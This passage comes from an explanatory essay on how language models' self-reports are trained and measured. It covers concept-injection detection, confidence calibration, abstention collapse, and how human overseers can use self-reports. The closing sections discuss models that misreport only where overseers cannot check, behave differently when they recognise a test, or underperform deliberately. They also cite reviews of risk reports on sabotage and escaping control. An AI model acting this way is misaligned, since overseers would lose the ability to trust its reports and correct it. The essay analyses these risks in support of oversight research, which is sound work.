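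Training also created a new boundary, which depends on the direction of the injected vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made vectors for the same concepts by other methods and rescaled them all to the same average length. They measured each method's similarity to the training method by the cosine between the vectors. Gemma detected 89% to 96% of vectors with a cosine of 0.80 or more and 64% at a cosine of 0.70, but at most 9% at 0.29 or below. The model therefore usually denies injections in unfamiliar directions, even at strengths it would easily detect in familiar ones. We can't tell how sharp the boundary is, because none of the methods had a cosine between 0.29 and 0.70.

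Some training runs shifted the model's criterion for reporting an injection. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa made the injections a quarter of the way through Gemma, the trained model claimed an injection in every clean trial. Even with injections at the usual layer, a test that varied the position of the injected token produced false alarms in 4% to 6% of clean trials.

The training damaged Gemma's other abilities. Scaling down the adapter reduced the damage, as the next table shows. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

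| Adapter strength | Injections detected | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 0% | 73.9% | 82.8% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 58.0% | 33.2% |
| 1 | 95% | 51.1% | 13.0% |

Learning to detect injections didn't help the models resist them. When the researchers injected vectors that favoured a particular wrong answer to a factual question, the trained Gemma gave that answer 39.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the untrained model.

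### A constant that raises detection

The training in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* changed much less of the model. The researchers trained a single bias vector, which they added to the output of one layer's MLP in Gemma 3 27B on every run, with or without an injection. They trained it to produce the correct "yes" or "no", using 400 concepts and equal numbers of injected and ordinary runs. On 100 new concepts, the best version raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 54.7 points, still with no false alarms.

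Because the vector is the same on every run, it carries no information about whether an injection has occurred. It therefore seems to lower the criterion, which should increase false alarms. False alarms did not increase, and there are two possible explanations, which could both be true.

One possibility is that readings on ordinary runs are so far below the criterion that the model can lower the criterion a long way before those readings cross it. This requires high sensitivity. After training, the detection rate must be at least 74.7%, so the average injected reading is at least 0.67 spreads above the criterion. If the false-alarm rate is below 1%, the average ordinary reading is at least 2.33 spreads below it. Sensitivity (*d′*) is the sum of these two distances, so it must be at least 3.

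A constant can also improve sensitivity if it acts before a nonlinear step. Suppose an internal feature outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 3, or zero if the input is lower, and later layers add noise with a spread of 1. If the input is 0 on ordinary runs and 4 on injected runs, the outputs are 0 and 1, so *d′* is 1. Adding 2 to every input leaves the output at 0 on ordinary runs but raises it to 3 on injected runs, so *d′* rises to 3.

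The gates behind Gemma's default denial are nonlinear, so an effect like this is possible. The researchers found that the bias vector suppresses the main gate, while features in later layers contribute more to the answer. They describe the vector as lowering the threshold for an accurate report, but their results don't rule out an increase in sensitivity as well. To settle this, we would need detection rates at many strengths with and without the vector, including strengths below 2, which the training didn't cover.

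### Choosing the altered sentence

For introspection fine-tuning, Hahami and colleagues used their task of finding the altered sentence among ten, training the model to give that sentence's number. A general shift towards answering "yes" does not help on this task. The 1-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6% on average across layers and strengths. Training on random vectors raised accuracy only to 14.9%, so the improvement required vectors that represent concepts. The model's other abilities declined much less than those of Gemma 2 9B, with its MMLU score falling from 49.1% to 46.7%.

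This is strong evidence of better sensitivity, but it doesn't show where on the error curve the improvement lies. The 3-billion-parameter Llama rose from 14.4% to 34.7% and the 8-billion-parameter one from 16.8% to 28.3%, but both had already reached 100% at their best combinations of layer and strength. Training extended these models' ability to more combinations. Some of the new combinations could involve weaker injections, which would mean a narrower margin, while others could differ only in layer.

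A more direct test of the margin is to ask the model which of two sentences has the stronger injection. Hahami and colleagues did not train on this task. Before training, the smallest model usually chose the weaker injection, with an average accuracy of 30.2%. Training raised this to 52.2%, which removed the reversed preference but left the model close to the 50% expected from guessing. The results lack a measurement of accuracy at one layer as the difference in strength shrinks.

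### Training models to report what they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, had models answer a trivia question in one conversation and say in another whether they knew the answer. A model scored two points for a right answer and a "yes", nothing for a wrong answer and a "yes", and one point for any "no". To train each model, they made many copies of it with small random changes to its weights, scored each copy, and moved the model towards the changes that scored best.

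| Model | *d′* before | *d′* after | "Yes" rate before | "Yes" rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 54% | 38% | 43% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 18% | 51% | 36% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 19% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 15% | 58% | 54% | 56% |

The "yes" rates changed a lot, so the criterion probably moved too, but that shift can't explain the rise in *d′*. The probability that the models assigned to "yes" also separated right answers from wrong ones better. Its AUROC rose to about 0.75 in the Qwen models, with the 3-billion-parameter version starting at 0.60. Qwen2.5 1.5B is the clearest case because its accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement in its reports didn't come from knowing more.

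The ability also carried over to an instruction that the training had never used. When Park and colleagues told the 3-billion-parameter Qwen to say "I don't know" if it didn't know an answer, its choice to answer or abstain matched whether it was right in 78.1% of cases, up from 59.9%.

A test with invented facts is less convincing. The researchers taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia. *d′* on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, but the share of reports that matched the model's performance fell from 53.9% to 49.0%, almost exactly what it would have scored by always saying "no". It must have said "yes" very rarely, which makes the *d′* estimate imprecise and suggests that the criterion was badly placed for the new facts.

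Overall, sensitivity improved, but we don't know whether the margin narrowed, because the researchers compared each report with a single answer rather than with the model's accuracy over several sampled answers to the same question.

### Training on a probe's estimates

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained models to report what a probe detected in their activations. They sampled 20 responses to each trivia question from a reasoning model and used a probe to estimate the chance that each answer was right. They then replaced the confidence stated in each response with the probe's estimate, discarded responses whose wording didn't fit the new figure, and trained an earlier version of the model on 10,000 of the rest. The trained model states its confidence without the probe.

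After training, Qwen3-14B's average calibration error on three sets of factual questions it hadn't trained on fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and its AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Rescaling the model's original confidence, which can only move the criterion, reduced the calibration error to 0.274 and left the AUROC almost unchanged. Moving the criterion could therefore explain much of the improvement in calibration, but not the better ranking.

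Xi and colleagues also come closer than the other studies to showing where such an improvement lies. They also trained a model on the share of its 20 answers that were right, instead of the probe's estimates. This share was the more accurate label, but the model trained on it was less well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.227 on the new question sets. When they reordered the same labels to follow the probe's ranking, the error fell to 0.145. They suggest that a model can learn the probe's ranking more easily because it comes from the model's own activations.

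Questions with a sampled accuracy below 5% accounted for 92% of the improvement in Brier score from this reordering. These are clear cases if the boundary is one half, so most of the gain doesn't come from a narrower margin. However, this comparison is between two trained models, so it doesn't show which questions account for the whole gain over the untrained model.

Some confident errors remained after training. In a multiple-choice test, the researchers reordered the options and looked for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer every time. The probe's average estimate for these answers was 67%, and the trained models' confidence was also high. Training a model to repeat a probe's estimates can't correct errors that the probe also makes.

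Xi and colleagues sampled ten answers to each test question, so they could run a rough version of the missing test. They could group the questions by sampled accuracy and count, before and after training, how often stated confidence is above one half when accuracy is below it, or the reverse.

### Training agents on the outcomes of their tasks

An agent on a long task can't check its forecast of whether it will succeed until the task ends. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, at each step of a household task, its chance of eventual success. The tasks took place in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. The model attempted each training task six times, and after each attempt the training procedure scored every forecast from that attempt against the outcome.

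Four versions of this training reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so, as Hathidara notes, an agent that always stated 5.7% would have almost no calibration error. Much of the improvement therefore came from lowering the agent's average confidence toward its low success rate.

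Its ranking also improved. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, compared with 0.708 for a version trained only to write its confidence in the right format. The gain was largest at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback from the simulator, where the AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. The agent had become better at recognizing which tasks it was likely to fail, but no better at telling successful attempts from failed attempts at the same task.

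Comparing tasks is the relevant test for a forecast of ability, so the result could include some narrowing. But at most 20 test tasks in each condition had both successes and failures, and these are the tasks most likely to lie near the edge of the agent's ability. The ranking could have improved mainly because forecasts got better for tasks that the agent always completes or always fails. To check this, we would need forecasts grouped by success rate, with many more attempts at each task.

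In another simulator, TextWorld, training did help the agent distinguish between attempts at the same task, but only in the first few steps. The agent became better at predicting chance variation between attempts, which is separate from predicting the limits of its ability.

### Training models to abstain

Training a model to abstain requires deciding which questions it should decline, and this decision can move the boundary between answering and abstaining. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) drew 16 answers to each question during training and rewarded abstention only if none was right. A question that the model gets right 4.2% of the time has an even chance of producing at least one right answer in 16 attempts, so the boundary is at about 4% sampled accuracy. The training usually discourages abstention even on questions that the model gets right only 10% of the time.

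The trained version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 83.5% of a set of competition mathematics problems and got 61.0% of those right, or 50.9% of all the problems. A version that Huang and colleagues trained only to check its reasoning never abstained and solved 51.2%. Declining about a sixth of the problems therefore lost the model almost no right answers, so most of its abstentions were probably on problems it had little chance of solving. That ability is useful, but it doesn't show how well the model handles borderline problems. The researchers report only overall scores, so the effect of training on the margin is unknown.

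Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests that penalizes wrong answers and gives no points for abstaining. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training with this rule can lead a model to abstain on everything, even when its chance of being right is well above the threshold.

Let *p* be the probability that the model answers, and *v* the internal score that determines it, so that *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*v*)). The usual training method combines the reward with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should pull the model back if it abstains too much. But the effects of both on *v* are multiplied by the same factor:

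*p*(1 − *p*)

This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time. When *p* is 0.00002, the factor is about 12,500 times smaller, so the reward and the penalty are both too weak to change the model's behaviour.

The collapse into abstaining begins if answering every question would lose points on average. Training then pushes the model towards abstaining on hard questions, and because the model handles all questions with the same weights, it also starts abstaining on easy ones. As it abstains more, its average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the collapse looks like progress.

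Che and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In all three runs, the median probability of answering, measured on 500 questions that the model could answer, fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers made the model answer anyway, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, the larger Qwen2.5-7B also stopped answering within ten steps, and it began answering again only after more than 6,000 steps.

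This is the clearest case of relocation in these studies. The model kept its knowledge, but its criterion moved so far that it declined questions well above the threshold for answering. An error curve for the collapsed model would show false denials even on its easiest questions.

A common training method can also move the threshold by accident. It draws a group of *G* responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If only one response in the group is an answer and the rest are abstentions, the result for that answer is

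+√(*G* − 1) if it is right, and −√(*G* − 1) if it is wrong

With a penalty of 4.5 points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%. But once answers become this rare, the training favours answering whenever that chance is above 50%, whatever the size of the penalty.

To fix this, Che and colleagues propose that the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and that software apply the threshold afterwards. The reward for the confidence report is one minus its squared error. On its own, this would reward the model for failing on purpose. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% earns 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% earns 1. Che and colleagues therefore add a bonus for right answers that is larger than the maximum reward for the report.

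With this training, the smaller model's confidence passed the threshold on 78% to 81% of the answerable questions, up from 47%, and its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. But its accuracy also rose, from 43% to 69%, so the improvement may reflect better self-knowledge, greater knowledge, or both. The confidence also came from a probe rather than from the model's stated answers about its confidence. To test whether this training narrows the margin in self-reports, researchers would have to train the model's stated confidence in the same way and compare it with sampled accuracy on questions near the threshold.

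## Self-reports in human oversight

A person who supervises a model can often tell whether its answer is right without relying on its self-reports, by running its code, looking up its sources or checking its arithmetic. She is more likely to ask the model how sure it is when these checks are inconclusive. If the cases that are hard for her to check also tend to lie close to the model's boundaries, she will rely on self-reports mostly where they are least accurate.

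This selection argument combines the error curve with an assumption about when people consult self-reports, and no published study appears to test it directly. Suppose a developer validates a model's reports on 10,000 cases. The model is wrong on 1% of the 9,000 cases far from the boundary and on 30% of the 1,000 near it, which makes 390 errors, or 3.9%. In the noise model, with the criterion at the boundary, the 1% and 30% rates correspond to distances of about 2.3 and 0.5 spreads. An overseer then consults the reports on all the near cases and 500 of the far ones. Of these 1,500 reports, 305 are wrong, a rate of 20%. The rate is higher because a larger share of her cases lie near the boundary, although the model's error rate at each distance is unchanged.

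The effect depends on how much the cases she finds difficult overlap with those the model finds difficult. The next table keeps the number of consulted cases at 1,500 and changes the mix of cases.

| Near cases consulted | Far cases consulted | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 305 | 20% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 160 | 11% |
| 150 | 1,350 | 59 | 3.9% |
| 0 | 1,500 | 15 | 1% |

In the third row, the questions she finds hard are unrelated to the ones the model finds hard, so validation gives the right figure. In the last row, she asks only questions that are easy for the model, and the reports are more accurate than they were in validation. Validation can also underestimate accuracy if the developer used a benchmark of unusually hard questions. An overseer can avoid these assumptions by checking a random sample of the cases in which she consulted the reports, if the truth about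 those cases later becomes known. With 200 checks and an error rate of 20%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points.

### Cases that are hard for people

The best available evidence on whether people and models find the same cases hard comes from Shi and colleagues, who collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items that resemble oversight work, such as deciding whether an agent's plan is safe. Unassisted committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and a Claude Sonnet model on 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, and Sonnet was right and the committees wrong on 15.5%. Sonnet was therefore wrong on 59% of the items that the committees got wrong, but on only 20% of those they got right.

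The difficulties for humans and models overlap, but far from completely. On held-out items, their errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and a Gemini model.

This supports only part of the selection argument. A committee that is wrong may also be confident, and then nobody would think to consult the model. Sonnet's errors may lie far from its own boundary, if it would give the same wrong answer every time. Because Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, the items include few of the easy cases that make up most of the worked example. Their data could support a more direct test. The raters stated their confidence on a five-point scale and the researchers sampled five answers from each model, so someone could check whether the models' sampled accuracy is closer to one half on items where the raters were unsure.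 With five samples, the standard error for a single item would be as high as 22 percentage points, so the test would need to compare large groups of items.

### A buffer around the threshold

An overseer can also act on a reading only when it clears the threshold by a safety margin, or buffer, and send the remaining cases to a person. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Skill Add Value?*, analyse a rule of this kind for a different decision, which is whether to give an agent a "skill", a set of reusable instructions, before it starts a task. The relevant quantity is the gain, meaning the agent's success rate with the skill minus its success rate without it. They estimate the gain from similar past tasks that the agent attempted both ways. If the estimate is *g*, the error band is *B* and the threshold is *t*, the rule is:

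- Use the skill if *g* − *B* > *t*.
- Don't use it if *g* + *B* ≤ *t*.
- Otherwise, defer the decision.

If the true gain is within *B* of the estimate, every decision to use or withhold the skill is correct. A deferred case has an estimate within *B* of the threshold and a true gain within *B* of the estimate, so its true gain is within 2*B* of the threshold. A rule with no option to defer would make mistakes only when the true gain is within *B* of the threshold. The three-way rule avoids those mistakes, but it may defer cases from a range twice as wide.

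The same reasoning applies to a model's chance of being right. With a threshold of 80% and a band of 5 points, an overseer would accept answers with an estimated chance above 85%, reject those at 75% or below, and send the rest to a person. As long as the estimates are within 5 points of the true chance, that person sees only questions on which the model's true chance is between 70% and 90%. The estimate could come from the model's stated confidence, a probe's reading or a record of past results.

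A valid band can be too wide to be useful. In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, the band has three parts: the distance between the past tasks and the new one, the difference in gain that comparing task descriptions misses, and chance variation in the outcomes. With six past tasks, each attempted once with the skill and once without, chance variation alone extends the 95% band at least 1.11 on each side. Since a gain can't be larger than 1, the rule would defer every case at a threshold of zero. Three attempts per condition reduce the chance variation part to 0.64, and by the same formula it would take about 740 pairs of attempts to reach 0.10. Their main experiments use a two-way rule.

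More attempts at the past tasks don't reduce the other two parts. Xu and colleagues prove that, without some assumption linking past tasks to the new one, the records are consistent with the skill either helping or doing harm. An overseer makes a similar assumption when she applies a band from validation to the cases she finds hard.

Self-reports would have been a poor source of estimates for this decision. When Xu and colleagues asked three agents whether a skill would help, the agents chose to use it on more than 91% of tasks in 14 of 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. In all 15 combinations, a predictor based on past results was better than the agents at ranking tasks by how much the skill would help.

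### The cost of sending cases to people

A buffer also gives people more cases to review, and people make mistakes too. The next table shows the results of applying buffers of different widths to the 10,000 cases in the worked example, using the noise model. The last column gives the highest error rate people could have on the deferred cases without the buffer increasing the total number of errors.

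| Buffer on each side | Cases sent to people | Remaining model errors | Break-even human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 390 | |
| 0.5 spreads | 620 | 174 | 35% |
| 1 spread | 1,450 | 68 | 22% |
| 2 spreads | 4,270 | 6 | 9% |

The widest buffer removes nearly all the model's errors, but more than three quarters of the cases it sends to people are far cases, which the model almost always got right. The buffer is worthwhile only if those people are wrong less than 9% of the time. The committees in the study by Shi and colleagues were wrong on 37.5% of items, and at that rate all three buffers would do more harm than good. This comparison is harsh, because the items were difficult by design and the raters came from an online recruitment service. Specialists with more time might do much better.

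People may also correct fewer errors once they have seen the model's suggestions. Unassisted committees were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. Committees that chose from Sonnet's top three answers were right on only 20.6% of those items, although they did better on items that Sonnet got right. The study doesn't establish that the suggestions caused the difference, but a cautious overseer would record a reviewer's judgement before revealing the model's.

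Confidence was also a weak guide to which cases to hand over. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human group, even the routing rule that did best on the test items was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always relying on the better of the two sources.

Errors near a threshold don't always justify a buffer. Withholding a skill that would raise an agent's success rate from 50% to 51% forgoes a gain of only one percentage point. If losses grow with distance from the boundary in this way, many of the errors the overseer meets in the worked example do little harm. A steel beam, by contrast, collapses under a load 0.1% above its limit just as it does under one 30% above. The case for a buffer is therefore strongest where a small difference in the underlying quantity makes a large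 difference to the outcome.

### When a model's assessment contradicts its answer

An overseer may also ask a model whether its conclusion is justified, and the model may answer "no". Agolli shows that such verdicts can be reliable in general but wrong in most cases where they would overturn the conclusion.

He imagines an agent that reaches 1,000 conclusions and receives a warning about each from a critic who is right nine times in ten, so only 100 conclusions rest on sound reasoning. The agent keeps a conclusion when an internal signal is present, which happens for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions and 45 of the 900 unsound ones, so it keeps 140. The agent's self-assessment can't use this signal and relies on a separate, fallible check. The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions (92%), but it rejects 101 of the conclusions the agent keeps, and it is wrong about 57 of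 those (56%), which are sound.

The selection in this example comes from disagreement rather than distance from a boundary, because when the agent keeps a conclusion despite a negative verdict, the signal for that conclusion is usually present.

A negative self-assessment is still a useful reason to check a conclusion. Suppose the agent gains one point for reporting a sound conclusion and loses one for reporting an unsound one, and that each check subtracts 0.2 points but always reveals whether the conclusion is sound. Reporting all 140 conclusions unchecked earns 50 points, and dropping the 101 rejected ones reduces this to 37. Checking all 140 earns 67 points, but checking only the rejected ones earns 73.8, because 38 of the 39 conclusions that the self-assessment approves are sound. Agolli therefore warns against training agents simply to make their conclusions and self-assessments agree,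 since this could remove the information that makes the checks efficient.

The result depends on a very informative signal. Of the 940 conclusions that the self-assessment rejects, 880 are unsound, so keeping any of them is worthwhile only if the signal is at least about 15 times as common among sound conclusions as among unsound ones. In Agolli's example it is 19 times as common. If the signal were slightly weaker, it would be better to follow the self-assessment and reject all 940. Agolli also acknowledges that no study has shown that a current model is built this way. The available evidence concerns whether models' answers are correct, not whether their reasoning is sound.

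When a criticism contradicts a reported status, an overseer can't tell from the contradiction alone which to believe. In the beam problems where the two conflicted, the criticism was right. To decide how much weight to give a negative verdict, an overseer needs to know how often such verdicts are right in cases of disagreement, which can't be inferred from overall accuracy.

### Errors that a buffer cannot catch

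The buffers in the worked example remove errors on far cases because the noise model attributes these errors to chance, which rarely puts a reading far on the wrong side. If all 90 errors on far cases came instead from false facts that the language model recalls with high confidence every time, all 90 readings would clear even the widest buffer, and the overseer would act on every one. Qwen3.5-9B made an error of this kind when it forecast an 88% chance of success on a task that it failed 32 times in a row.

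Deliberate misreporting would be even harder to deal with. A model that could tell which cases an overseer was unable to check might misreport only those, whether or not they were near a boundary. If it reported honestly whenever someone could check, its error rate in validation would not reveal the misreporting. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have no agreed way to test whether advanced AI systems would try to weaken or escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but she thinks it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

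Developers who argue that their models are safe therefore need other evidence. None of the eight main claims about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is about the models' reports on themselves. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report bases the second claim partly on experience with earlier models, the way Anthropic trained the current ones, and an assessment of their alignment. Claude's own review of the argument is in a separate section, after the overall judgement of risk.

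METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes the review as questioning the method but affirming the conclusion.

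METR (2026) earlier reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed with it mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, so good results may not carry over to real use. This is again a selection problem, but here the tested cases differ from the important ones in whether the model takes them for tests, not in their distance from a boundary.

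Limited capability is useful evidence of safety because evaluators can measure much of it without trusting a model's self-reports, although a model could distort the measurements by deliberately underperforming. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is clearly safe in that respect, whatever its aims. As models become more capable, this evidence will answer fewer questions about safety, and developers may feel more pressure to rely on self-reports for the rest.
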